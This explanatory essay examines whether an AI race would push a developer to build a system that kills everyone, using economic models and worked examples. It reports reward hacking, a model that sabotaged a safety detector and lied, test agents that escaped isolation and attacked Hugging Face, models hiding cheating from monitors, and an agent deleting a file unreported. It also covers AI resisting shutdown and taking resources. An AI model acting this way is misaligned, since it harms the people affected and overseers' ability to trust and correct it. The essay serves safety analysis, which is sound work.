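# Would a race among AI developers lead the winner to build a system that destroys humanity for profit?

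## The scenario and the terms needed to test it

A handful of companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they compete for the same customers, investors and staff. One argument about the dangers of AI is that competition will push these companies to keep making their systems more powerful, because more powerful systems sell better, until the leading company owns one that is able to kill everyone and does so. Versions of this argument have appeared for years in essays and online debates, and economists have recently put parts of it into formal models.

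A developer is a company that builds the most capable systems and decides how fast to advance them. As of December 2026, the leading developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with Meta and Elon Musk's AI company also in the race. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI systems went in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Developers also report that each model now helps to build a better successor, according to Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’*. The scenario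 concerns a later successor to these models.

### The chain of steps

Laid out in order, the argument has six steps:

1. Developers seek profit.
2. A more capable system earns more profit.
3. The first developer to reach a very capable system earns by far the most.
4. Each developer, afraid that a rival will get there first, therefore moves money and time from safety work to speed.
5. The winner goes on raising capability after it has won, because that still pays.
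6. At some point its system is able to kill everyone, and does.

Capability means how much a system can do. Real systems are good at some things and poor at others, but economists usually represent capability as a single number that a developer can raise. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed between zero (a pause) and one (a full race). A firm's capability is its starting level plus its accumulated speed since then. Before any disaster, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profit at the rate e^(α*A* − β*B*), where α and β are positive and α is larger. This formula expresses the second step, in which a firm's own progress raises its profit and its rival's progress lowers it. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance equally.

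For the next two steps, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn assume that firms see enormous value in being first and that whatever a firm spends on speed it cannot spend on safety, according to a description of their working paper by the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy (2026). In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) takes the third step to its limit by setting the loser's payoff at about zero.

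The fifth step depends on what "winning" means. In Tan's model, the race has a finish line and the system that crosses it is the dangerous one, so nobody has to keep going afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line. The leader can always earn more by advancing further, and must decide at every moment whether to do so. If the system that wins the race is still harmless, the scenario needs a reason for the winner to keep going once competitive pressure has eased.

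The last step involves a misaligned system, one that pursues something other than what its developer intended. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, gives the example of a coal company using a system that aggressively maximises the coal it digs. This suits the company very well in the short run. But if the system later gains enough resources and control to keep mining to a destructive degree, it harms the company's own people along with everyone else. In this argument, a catastrophe is the extreme case, in which an AI system kills all or nearly all people, including the developer's owners.

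### The objection from dead customers

Many companies have made money from products that kill. A tobacco company can prosper for decades because its customers die slowly and new ones take up smoking. A developer whose system killed everyone would have no customers left, and no owners to spend what it had earned. Its executives, shareholders and engineers would be dead, along with their children. Even an entirely selfish owner, willing to poison a river for a slightly higher profit margin, has reason to avoid building such a system.

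Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a winner of the Turing Award in computing, said at a press event in Paris that people could turn off the data centre running a future system. He added that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He made the same point in an online exchange that year, saying that at worst nobody would find a way to make such systems safe, and so nobody would deploy them (Mowshowitz, 2023, *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*).

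People on the other side also take the objection seriously. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, opens with the same puzzle: if the thesis in the book's title is right, the builders are not following their own incentives. The economists build the objection into their models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, so even a firm that cares only about money has something to lose.

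### Deliberate, gamble and mistake

The strength of the objection depends on what the winner is assumed to know. The claim that a developer would destroy humanity for profit could mean that it would do so deliberately, knowingly risk doing so, or misjudge the danger.

The objection applies in full to the deliberate version, in which the developer is certain that its system will kill everyone and releases it for the money, because no one would be left to make or spend any. Delay is about the only way around this. AI Impacts points out that in many scenarios the catastrophe comes decades after the decisions that caused it. A seventy-year-old owner who expects it in forty years could enjoy the profits and die of old age first. A few prominent people have said that they would not much mind if machines replaced humanity, but profit isn't their reason.

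The gamble version needs expected value, the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. A raffle ticket with a one-in-ten chance of $50 has an expected value of $5. *Facing AI extinction* (2023), an essay in *New Scientist*, says many people might deploy a system with a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful, even if it had a 1% chance of escaping their control and killing everyone.

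Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer is worth $100 billion today and would be worth $300 billion if the release went well, but nothing after a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the expected value of releasing is 0.99 × $300 billion, or $297 billion, nearly three times the company's current value. Counted purely as lost business, extinction is no worse than bankruptcy, which companies often risk.

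The owners would also die in the catastrophe. Suppose that together they count their deaths as a further loss of *L* billion dollars. Releasing now then has an expected value of 297 − 0.01*L*, which falls below 100 once *L* exceeds 19,700. So owners who value their survival at more than $19.7 trillion refuse the gamble, and owners who value it at less accept. At a 10% chance of catastrophe, the threshold is $1.7 trillion. Whether the prospect of their own deaths would deter the owners in this version therefore depends on how likely the catastrophe is, how large the gain is and how much they want to live.

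Grace describes a similar choice for a single employee, who must either deploy the largest model yet or try to call the project off. The employee thinks there is a 1% chance that this is the model that turns out to be dangerous, and cares a great deal about humanity's future, but not ten times as much as about their own career. The expected loss from deploying is then less than a tenth of a career, and calling the project off would harm their career more than that. A commenter under Mowshowitz's transcript claimed that a corporation would press a button with a 50% chance of multiplying its revenue by ten and a 50% chance of destroying the Earth. On revenue alone, pressing is the better choice, since the average result is five times today's revenue. The objection disputes whether the people deciding would consider only revenue.

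In the mistake version, the developer wrongly thinks its system is safe. Wanting to live gives the developer a strong reason to look for the danger, but doesn't help if nobody notices the error. LeCun's remark depends on the condition "if you realize". Another commenter under the transcript thought the real disagreement was about how much warning people would get and how reliably a company like Meta would stop. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* blames mistakes and self-deception much more than cold calculation, and offers some precedents. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded, and Thomas Midgley got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe.

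A release can easily be both a gamble and a mistake. Suppose the invented developer's owners value their lives at $5 trillion. If they believe the chance of catastrophe is 1%, they expect releasing to be worth $297 billion − $50 billion, or $247 billion, and they go ahead. If the true chance is 20%, releasing is worth $240 billion − $1,000 billion, a loss of $760 billion, and they would have refused had they known. They knowingly took a risk but greatly underestimated it.

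### A free-market economist's case

"Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers", an essay by James D. Miller, is the plainest statement of the whole argument. Miller likes markets. He has a doctorate in economics from the University of Chicago and wrote a free-market textbook. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2013) introduced him as an associate professor at Smith College and the author of *Singularity Rising*. He argues that anyone who thinks smarter-than-human AI would seriously threaten human survival should worry about what markets will do with it, even if they otherwise admire markets. He assumes the threat and argues about the incentives.

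Miller starts from Smith's observation that people mind a small injury of their own more than the deaths of a hundred thousand strangers. Markets work well despite this selfishness, since a selfish baker earns more by baking better bread. But they work badly when there are externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people other than those who make the decision. Miller's example is a bakery's noise. The neighbours suffer from it but the baker doesn't pay for it, so a bakery that spends nothing on keeping quiet can undercut one that does.

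Miller then makes the problem harder in stages. A few neighbours can bargain with a noisy baker, who might compensate them with bread. Smoke over a whole city affects too many people for bargaining, but a government can regulate it. Pollution that spreads across the globe requires governments to cooperate, which they do much less well. If the benefits come now and the harm comes later, politicians have little reason to act. And if people cannot even agree on whether the pollution is harmful, or when its effects will show, the problem is nearly hopeless. Miller thinks AI has all of these features, as well as trillions of dollars of profit. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that firms capture the gains from advancing the most capable systems but do not factor the cost of catastrophic risk into their decisions about release and scale.

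Unlike a baker, who can live on the quiet side of town, a developer's owners cannot live away from a catastrophe. The private loss is the owners' loss from an accident, and the social loss is the total loss to everyone, including the owners. If a factory's chemical spill would ruin $1 million of its own stock and do $50 million of damage to the town, the private loss is $1 million and the social loss is $51 million. With a 5% chance of a spill, a $100,000 safety valve that removes the risk saves the factory only $50,000 on average. A selfish owner therefore doesn't buy it, although it would save everyone together $2.55 million on average.

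The gap between private and social loss is far larger in an AI catastrophe. Each owner loses everything, as the objection says, but if a developer has a thousand owners in a world of eight billion people, the owners account for only one in eight million of the deaths. AI Impacts concludes that a person choosing for private gain will take more risk than would be best for everyone, even if that person dislikes the thought of extinction. The economists' models differ in how much of this gap they include. Tan counts only the two racers' losses, so the social loss is just twice the private one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms care only about their own lost profits, and the two economists note that firms that also felt some of the social loss would find it easier to hold back.

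The other part of Miller's argument is rivalry. A firm that slows down risks being overtaken, and an engineer who refuses to do the work knows that somebody else will take the job. He thinks competition could keep everyone building even if they all knew that they were "pushing humanity towards extinction" and would each sacrifice a lot of wealth to lower the risk. Economists call such a trap an equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own.

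Suppose two developers each choose to go fast or slowly. If both go slowly, each earns 3. If both go fast, each earns 2. If only one goes fast, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. Going fast earns more whatever the rival does, so the only equilibrium is for both to go fast, and each earns 2 when both could have earned 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Axios used that name for the AI companies' position in July 2026, when employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a statement that no lab could risk slowing down alone. In *How to stop the AI apocalypse*, the economist Kaushik Basu similarly warns that corporations acting separately, each in its own interest, may produce the worst outcome for everyone.

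But this result depends on the payoffs. If racing ahead alone is dangerous enough to cut its payoff from 4 to 2.5, both developers going fast is still an equilibrium. Both going slowly is now one too, because a developer that speeds up while its rival stays slow drops from 3 to 2.5. Miller's essay doesn't give payoffs, and his best illustration is the engineer, who is easy to replace and changes little by quitting. The head of the leading developer, by contrast, can decide to slow the most advanced work in the world, at least until a rival catches up, and has as much to lose as anyone.

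Miller proposes letting the AI companies collude, which is an odd remedy for a free-market economist. Adam Smith warned that people in the same trade seldom meet without conspiring to raise prices, and Miller would use that tendency to slow the race. The companies would innovate less and charge more, which is normally why collusion is forbidden. He admits that they might also grow too powerful, or even use their position to take over the world.

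## How a system built for profit could kill its owners and customers

Economic models of the race mostly assume that a capable enough system is dangerous, and calculate how fast companies will approach that point. They leave out how a product comes to threaten the people who pay for it. A chatbot that answers a question and then waits for the next one can do little damage by itself, but customers will pay much more for a system that can take over a whole job.

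### From useful agent to danger

Handing over a job is hardly worthwhile if the customer has to spell out every step. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, compares giving work to an advanced AI with taking a car to a mechanic, where the driver reports an odd noise and leaves the mechanic to find the cause. AI companies now sell agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Within a year, the best agents went from completing 2.5% of a set of freelance jobs to doing passable work on about a fifth, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

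An agent that chooses its own methods also chooses its own intermediate goals. A system told to clean a factory does better if it first secures plenty of supplies. More money, computing power and access help with almost any task, and so does staying switched on until the task is finished. AI researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, adds that developers may train systems to acquire resources, because a system that is good at this can do more valuable work.

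People can get in the way of such goals because they own things the agent could use, and they can interrupt it, correct it or turn it off. A weak agent has to ask permission or stop. A stronger one may find a way around a restriction, and one strong enough to defeat every human defence could kill the people who imposed it. The agent's goal can stay the same as it becomes more capable, so its good behaviour while weak is poor evidence of how it will behave once it is strong.

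A system that always did what its developer meant would not kill its owners and customers, because nobody who asks for a clean factory wants to die as a result. Anyone making the argument therefore has to explain why profitable training might produce a misaligned system.

### What training rewards

Developers get much of an agent's skill from reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. But a score only approximates what the developer wants. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a boat-racing game in which an agent kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the course. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets the score without doing the job.

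Very hard tasks make the problem worse. In early 2025, Palisade Research asked several models to beat Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any of them. TIME reported that OpenAI's o1-preview, while losing one game, edited the file that recorded where the pieces stood. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's executive director, said that rewarding models for solving difficult challenges trains them "to be relentless".

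A system might learn from such training to finish the task regardless of the consequences, or it might learn to pursue the grader's approval for its own sake. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty; in the other's, the two preferences were swapped. They then gave each copy programming tasks in which it had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the task.

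A late version of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. A model that followed its developer would have shown the opposite pattern, since the leadership always preferred the opposite of what the grader rewarded. For an earlier version from the same training run, the figures were 40% and 24%. OpenAI had given these versions no safety training, so the results don't show how o3 behaved for customers. But they suggest that the training that makes a model more capable can also make it more responsive to what the grader rewards.

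A reward-seeking system is hard to detect and correct because it behaves just like a well-aligned one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. It passes the extra tests, so training has nothing to penalise. The two systems behave differently when nobody is grading, when the grader is wrong, or when the reward-seeking system can take control of the grading, which Højmark and colleagues mention as the extreme case. A system that cared only about its score, and had gained the power to set it, would have a reason to stop anyone from taking that power back, including the company that built it.

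That final step is an extrapolation, but Anthropic has shown that a model that learns to cheat can start misbehaving in other ways. In an experiment described in The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to lie about its aims. When researchers asked it to help with code for the safety study, it wrote a weaker tool for detecting misalignment. The other misbehaviour fell sharply when Anthropic told the model during training that cheating was allowed. So the spread isn't inevitable, but a developer has to know about the problem to apply the remedy.

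### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models on computers it meant to keep isolated. The agents got onto the internet, set up an unauthorised message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to an investigation by the independent evaluator METR, described in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 used the message board.

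OpenAI traced much of this to an earlier training run, in which its models had cheated in increasingly elaborate ways and the training had reinforced the habit. The agents also rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, and the attacks did not raise their scores, but they kept attacking because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found the answer.

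Anthropic disclosed four smaller incidents, also from hacking tests, in which its models broke into real systems. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic found that the models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and that they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. One model stopped when it realised that it was on the real internet, but it usually continued when investigators reran the episode. The models didn't coordinate with one another, hide their actions or pursue any aim beyond the exercise. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

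These incidents are evidence for the early part of the path, where an agent harms people outside its task because doing so seems useful for the task. In OpenAI's case, the agents also attacked their developer's own systems. But the models had weaker safeguards than the companies' public products, they had been assigned to hack something, and none of them tried to injure anyone. Whether such behavior could lead to killing everyone depends on what happens as agents become more capable.

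A more capable AI system could do more damage even if it is no more misaligned. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could have done catastrophic damage, one of his reasons for wanting the industry to slow down. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own hacking tests and found it in every model it examined. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models didn't cheat more often, but AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that the consequences could grow even if the rate stays constant, because a more capable model can cheat in ways that do more damage and are harder to detect. If a new model takes harmful shortcuts half as often as the old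 one, but each does ten times the damage, the same amount of work causes five times as much damage in total.

### What the system would gain by killing

A misaligned system that could kill everyone might still have no reason to. The simplest economic model of this choice, "Walrasian existential risk", is named after Léon Walras, the nineteenth-century economist behind the standard theory of markets. Everyone in the model starts with some goods and trades for the mix they like best, and prices adjust until supply equals demand. One trader is a superintelligent AI that can kill all the others before trading opens and take their goods.

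The theorem is that there is always an equilibrium in which the AI kills everybody, and that no other equilibrium leaves the AI better off. The proof relies on the AI always wanting more of every good. Killing everybody gets it everything there is, and it can't end up with more than that by trading.

Suppose the AI starts with 10 tonnes of steel and 2 of copper, while people start with 2 tonnes of steel and 10 of copper. Both sides value the metals equally and prefer a balanced mix. If they trade 4 tonnes of steel for 4 of copper, each side has 6 tonnes of each metal, and both are better off. But if the AI kills everyone and takes their metal, it has 12 tonnes of each.

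The result depends on several assumptions. The first is that killing uses no resources and always succeeds. If the AI would lose everything in a failed attempt, killing would beat trading on average in this example only if its chance of success were above 50%. The second is that the AI values only goods, not living people. The third is that the stock of goods is fixed, with no production now or later, so the AI loses nothing when the people who could make more die. The last is that the AI's wants have no limit. An AI that wanted only 6 tonnes of each metal would gain nothing by killing, though customers might prefer to buy a more ambitious one.

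Thompson brings future gains back into the argument, using the economist Mancur Olson's comparison of a roving bandit with a stationary one. The roving bandit takes everything and moves on. The stationary bandit rules the people it robs, so it takes only part of what they make and leaves them a reason to make more. Thompson applies this to an AI that cares nothing for people and that nobody can punish or escape.

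In each period, the AI can steal everything or collect a tax. Call the haul from stealing everything *S* and the tax *T*. After a theft, people have less reason to produce, so the AI gets only a smaller amount, *s*, in each later period. The AI's patience is a number δ between 0 and 1, where a δ of 0.9 means that a tonne next year is worth as much to it as 0.9 tonnes now. Taxing forever is worth *T*/(1 − δ), and stealing is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). The AI therefore prefers to tax when

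δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

Suppose that *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 5. By taxing, the AI gives up 70 this year and gains 25 in every later year, which is worth it if δ is at least 0.74. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, because software has no natural lifespan and can be backed up. Thompson also warns against building AIs that care only about the short term, because impatience leads to plunder in the model. Some safety researchers favour such AIs because they expect them to be less inclined to seek power.

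A rival or a newer model could still displace an AI that has no natural lifespan. If the AI expects a 30% chance of this each year, its δ can't be higher than 0.7, and in this example it takes everything at once. That expectation would be reasonable in a race where each model is soon replaced by the next.

The value of *s* is a larger difficulty. In Thompson's model, people are still there after the theft, producing less than before. If the AI has killed them, *s* is whatever it can produce without them. If its machines could make 25 a year from the land, metal and electricity that people leave behind, the AI would need a δ of at least 0.93 to prefer the tax. If they could make 30 or more, no amount of patience would make it prefer the tax, because those resources would yield at least as much.

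Thompson answers with comparative advantage, arguing that even an AI that is better than people at everything should spend its time on the hardest problems and leave routine work, such as producing zinc, to people. This is a good reason to trade with people who already exist, but it doesn't guarantee that their work is worth the resources they use. Farmers stopped keeping most of their horses after tractors arrived because horses needed feed and land, even though they could still pull ploughs. An AI that relied on people to run its power stations and chip factories would have a strong reason to keep them alive, but that reason would weaken as developers succeeded in their efforts to sell systems that do such work without people.

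Thompson also describes protections that don't depend on the AI's patience with a captive population. If people can punish theft, and lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI does better to trade honestly. If they can move to a rival AI that takes less, the local one has a reason to limit what it takes. Even an AI with only one chance to take from people might pay them in advance, since people who expected to be robbed would produce only enough to live on. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI that people can neither punish nor escape. If the AI could also replace human labour, that outcome would be possible under a wider range of conditions. Even when the argument holds, the owners survive under the rule of their own product, which takes what it wants from them.

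### Whether customers would punish an unsafe product

Customers don't want to buy something that might kill them, so competition might push developers towards safety. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety as well as capability. Customers can now compare products on some kinds of misbehaviour. In December 2026, the AI safety startup Gray Swan published a test of how often agents cheat, which covers 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was told to free up storage, deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The cheating rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

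In iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, says that companies running an open model themselves want reasonable alignment built in, and hopes that the tracker's comparison will set off a race to the top. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, so low cheating rates are compatible with commercial success. The rates depend on the test, however. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, but IT Brew reports an 11% chance of it cheating on CheatBench, a similar test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

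Customers can punish a fault, such as a deleted file, if they notice it and live to buy from someone else. But suppose a system has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that kills all its customers. There is about a 90% chance that it goes ten years without one, and any customers still alive to compare products would have seen no disaster. Better tests might reveal the danger sooner, but a system that behaves well because it expects to be graded would pass many of them. The models that AISI examined didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often left it out of their written reasoning.

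Fixing the faults that customers see could still remove the fatal one if both have the same cause. Højmark and colleagues found that training an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points. So a developer that stops rewarding cheating, even if only to please customers, may also get a less reward-seeking system. In an Anthropic test that recreated some of the conditions of its incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, which suggests some progress. But training against misbehaviour can also teach a system to hide it. Mantas Mazeika, who helped to create CheatBench, says that models may learn that evading their monitors is the most efficient way to earn a reward.

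*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) examines whether prices could weed out bad systems even in an idealised market. Firms in the model run machines whose software divides output between goods for people and new machines. The new machines carry copies of the software, sometimes with small errors, and some errors make a machine put slightly more of its output into copies of itself. If buyers can read the software perfectly, the price of these faulty machines drops, so firms use fewer of them and they die out. But if buyers have to judge machines by even slightly imprecise signs of performance, the only stable equilibrium is one in which machines make only more machines and people consume nothing.

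This happens because small faults are hard to see. Suppose a machine with a large fault makes 20% more copies of itself than a sound one, but buyers notice and cut its numbers by 40%, so it soon disappears. A machine with a fault one-twentieth the size makes only 1% more copies. In Ely and Szentes' model, the buyers' penalty shrinks much faster than the copying advantage as the fault gets smaller, so suppose the penalty is 400 times smaller, or 0.1%. The machine's numbers now grow by 0.9% in each generation. After 500 generations there are about 88 of these machines for every one at the start, while a sound machine has only replaced itself.

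Every firm in this model maximises its profit, and no machine intends to hurt anyone. The model leaves out a lot that a forecast would need. It has no government, and real people would notice that they had less to eat long before there was nothing left. But it shows that prices alone may fail to protect people from the products they buy, even when consumers own all the firms.

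## How far a developer without rivals would push capability

Suppose a developer has no rivals, either because nobody else can build such systems or because it has won the race and its lead is secure. Its customers can't switch to a competitor if it slows down. But it still earns more from a more capable system, and its owners would still die in a catastrophe, so they have to decide how far to push capability.

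### A rule for when to stop

Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) represents the danger simply, as a scale with a fatal level that nobody knows in advance. Reaching or passing that level causes a catastrophe, and anything below it is safe. Polborn's scale measures how loosely a developer restricts its AI, but it can measure capability instead.

Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that the fatal level is at or below capability *x*. Let *V*(*x*) be what the company is worth at *x* if there has been no catastrophe, and *L* what the owners' deaths would cost them beyond the money. A developer that advances to *x* and stops there can expect

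(1 − *F*(*x*))*V*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)*L*.

A little more capability makes the company more valuable if everyone survives, which adds (1 − *F*)*V*′. It also makes a catastrophe more likely, which subtracts *F*′(*V* + *L*). (The mark ′ stands for the rate at which a quantity rises with *x*.) The developer does best to stop where the gain and the loss are equal. Dividing both by 1 − *F* gives the stopping rule:

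*V*′(*x*) = *h*(*x*)[*V*(*x*) + *L*], where *h* = *F*′/(1 − *F*).

Here *h* is the hazard, the chance that the next small step in capability brings catastrophe given that none has happened yet. So the developer keeps increasing capability as long as the next step adds more to the company's value than *h* times everything the owners would lose.

Certain death is never worth choosing under this rule, because only the loss of *L* remains when *F* is 1. But accepting some risk is usually the best choice. In Polborn's model, the hazard rises gradually from zero once capability passes the last safe level. Just beyond that level, the extra profit outweighs the tiny danger, so an owner who cares at all about money goes at least a little further.

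The exception is an owner for whom *L* is infinite. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, once seemed to hold this view. When he heard that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans, he thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to take any chance of ending humanity. He later settled on a limit of about three in a million for that chance.

### What the owners lose and what everyone loses

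If a company worth $1 trillion can add $500 billion to its value with one step that carries a 1% risk of extinction, its expected value after the step is 0.99 × $1.5 trillion, or $1.485 trillion. That is a gain of $485 billion, not counting the value the owners place on their own lives.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that US government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they decide how much to spend on safety. If a thousand owners valued their own lives at the same figure, *L* would be $10 billion, and a 1% chance of losing it would be an expected loss of $100 million, which is tiny next to $485 billion. To refuse the step, they would have to value their lives at $48.5 billion each, as some very rich people might. The $10 million figure comes from people's willingness to accept small risks, and, as Polborn points out, it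 doesn't mean that many people would accept certain death for that price.

A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people is an expected loss of $80 trillion if each life is valued at an illustrative $1 million. That is about 165 times the company's expected gain.

The social version of the rule replaces *V* with the value of the technology to everyone and *L* with the value of everyone's lives. A lone developer goes too far if its share of the gains from the next step is larger than its share of what a catastrophe would destroy. In the example, the step would be worthwhile for humanity only if it produced about $81 trillion in benefits, more than 160 times what the company would earn. A technology that raised incomes everywhere for generations might produce that much, but the company would take the step either way.

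A developer that ignores other people's interests can also be too slow to build capable systems. Suppose a system for medical research would cost $60 billion to build and earn its developer $50 billion, while patients would gain $1 trillion beyond what they paid for it. If the risk of extinction were one in a million, the expected loss of life would be $8 billion, at the same $1 million per life. Humanity would be $982 billion better off with the system, but the developer would not build it because it would lose $10 billion. The same company could therefore recklessly build a dangerous system that was lucrative and neglect a much safer one that mostly benefited others.

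### How small steps add up

A developer usually makes a series of smaller decisions rather than one huge one. It releases a model, sees that nothing terrible has happened and starts on the next. If each step carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe within twenty steps is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

Owners might take all twenty steps without making a mistake. Suppose the company is worth $1 trillion at the start and the owners value their lives at $4 trillion in total. Each step has a 98% chance of adding $170 billion to the company's value, an expected gain of $166.6 billion, and a 2% chance that the owners lose the company and their lives. The expected loss is $100 billion on the first step and rises as the company grows. After twenty successful steps, the company is worth $4.4 trillion and the expected loss from another step is $168 billion, which is more than the expected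 gain, so the owners stop.

The owners would also have accepted the whole series if offered it on the first day. A 67% chance of a $4.4 trillion company, less a 33% chance of a $4 trillion loss, has an expected value of about $1.6 trillion, more than the $1 trillion they began with. This is the gamble version of the argument, with a one-in-three chance of killing everyone and no competitor involved. But if the owners valued their lives at $8 trillion, the first step would cost them an expected $180 billion and they would refuse it.

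Whether a developer should feel safe taking a twentieth step after nineteen safe ones depends on where the danger comes from. If every step is a separate gamble with a known 2% risk, the twentieth still carries a 2% risk. If there is a fixed level of capability that is fatal, survival shows that the levels already reached are safe, but the next step may be more dangerous than the last. Suppose the fatal level is equally likely to lie anywhere on a scale from 0 to 100. The first unit of progress carries a 1% risk. A developer that has safely reached 50 faces a 2% risk from the next unit, because the fatal level must lie within the remaining 50 units, and at 90 the risk is 10%.

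Surviving earlier steps is better evidence of safety if the technology might be harmless at every level, as Polborn's model allows. Suppose a developer initially thinks AI is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 2% risk at each step. After twenty safe steps, it should put the chance of harmlessness at about 60%. The risk of the next step has then fallen from 1% to 0.8%, which is only modest reassurance after twenty successes.

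All this assumes that the developer's estimates are sound. Polborn calls it "pure fantasy" that Compton's colleagues could place the risk of igniting the atmosphere just below three in a million, since the real uncertainty was whether they had the right physical model. Bomb designers sometimes had the wrong one. An early hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the calculated force because its designers had treated lithium-7, an isotope in its fuel, as nearly inert, which it wasn't under the new conditions of that explosion. A developer could make a similar error about an agent that has behaved well only while it was too weak to do otherwise.

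### When the lead is secure

A company that has won the race has more to lose than a struggling one, which shifts the stopping rule towards caution. Limited liability caps what shareholders can lose, so this effect is weaker for a company close to bankruptcy.

Whether the winner carries on also depends on what further capability would earn. In Polborn's model its only use is to beat rivals, so a single developer chooses a safer level than competitors do. Real customers will pay a monopolist for a better product. If each unit of capability raises the company's value by a constant percentage *g*, then *V*′ equals *gV*, and the stopping rule becomes

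*g*/*h* = 1 + *L*/*V*.

If the owners put a fixed price on their lives, *L*/*V* shrinks as the company grows, so with *g* at 10%, a very large company would keep increasing capability until the hazard was nearly 10% per unit. Whether a secure winner keeps pushing also depends on demand. If the system already does almost everything that customers will pay for, more capability adds little value, and the winner stops much earlier.

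A secure winner can also wait. Tan notes that under the standard theory of irreversible investment, a company should delay when a mistake would be costly, but that the fear of being overtaken undermines this advice. If a year of safety work would halve the 1% risk of the $500 billion step, a year's delay would cost the company $25 billion at an interest rate of 5%. Halving the risk would save it about $7.5 billion, if its thousand owners value their lives at $10 million each. The company would therefore wait about three and a half months for such an improvement, but not a year. The same improvement would be worth $40 trillion to humanity.

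### How much risk a whole society would accept

Humanity as a whole might also accept some risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines a planner who wants the best for everyone and decides how long to run an AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by about 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Population size does not affect the planner's decision, because each person shares in both the growth and the danger.

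Jones's planner stops when

*v*(*c*) = *g*/δ,

where *g* is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A year of life in the United States is worth around $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, *g*/δ is 10, and the planner runs the AI until people are rich enough for *v* to reach 10. At a 2% risk, *g*/δ is only 5, and the planner never switches it on.

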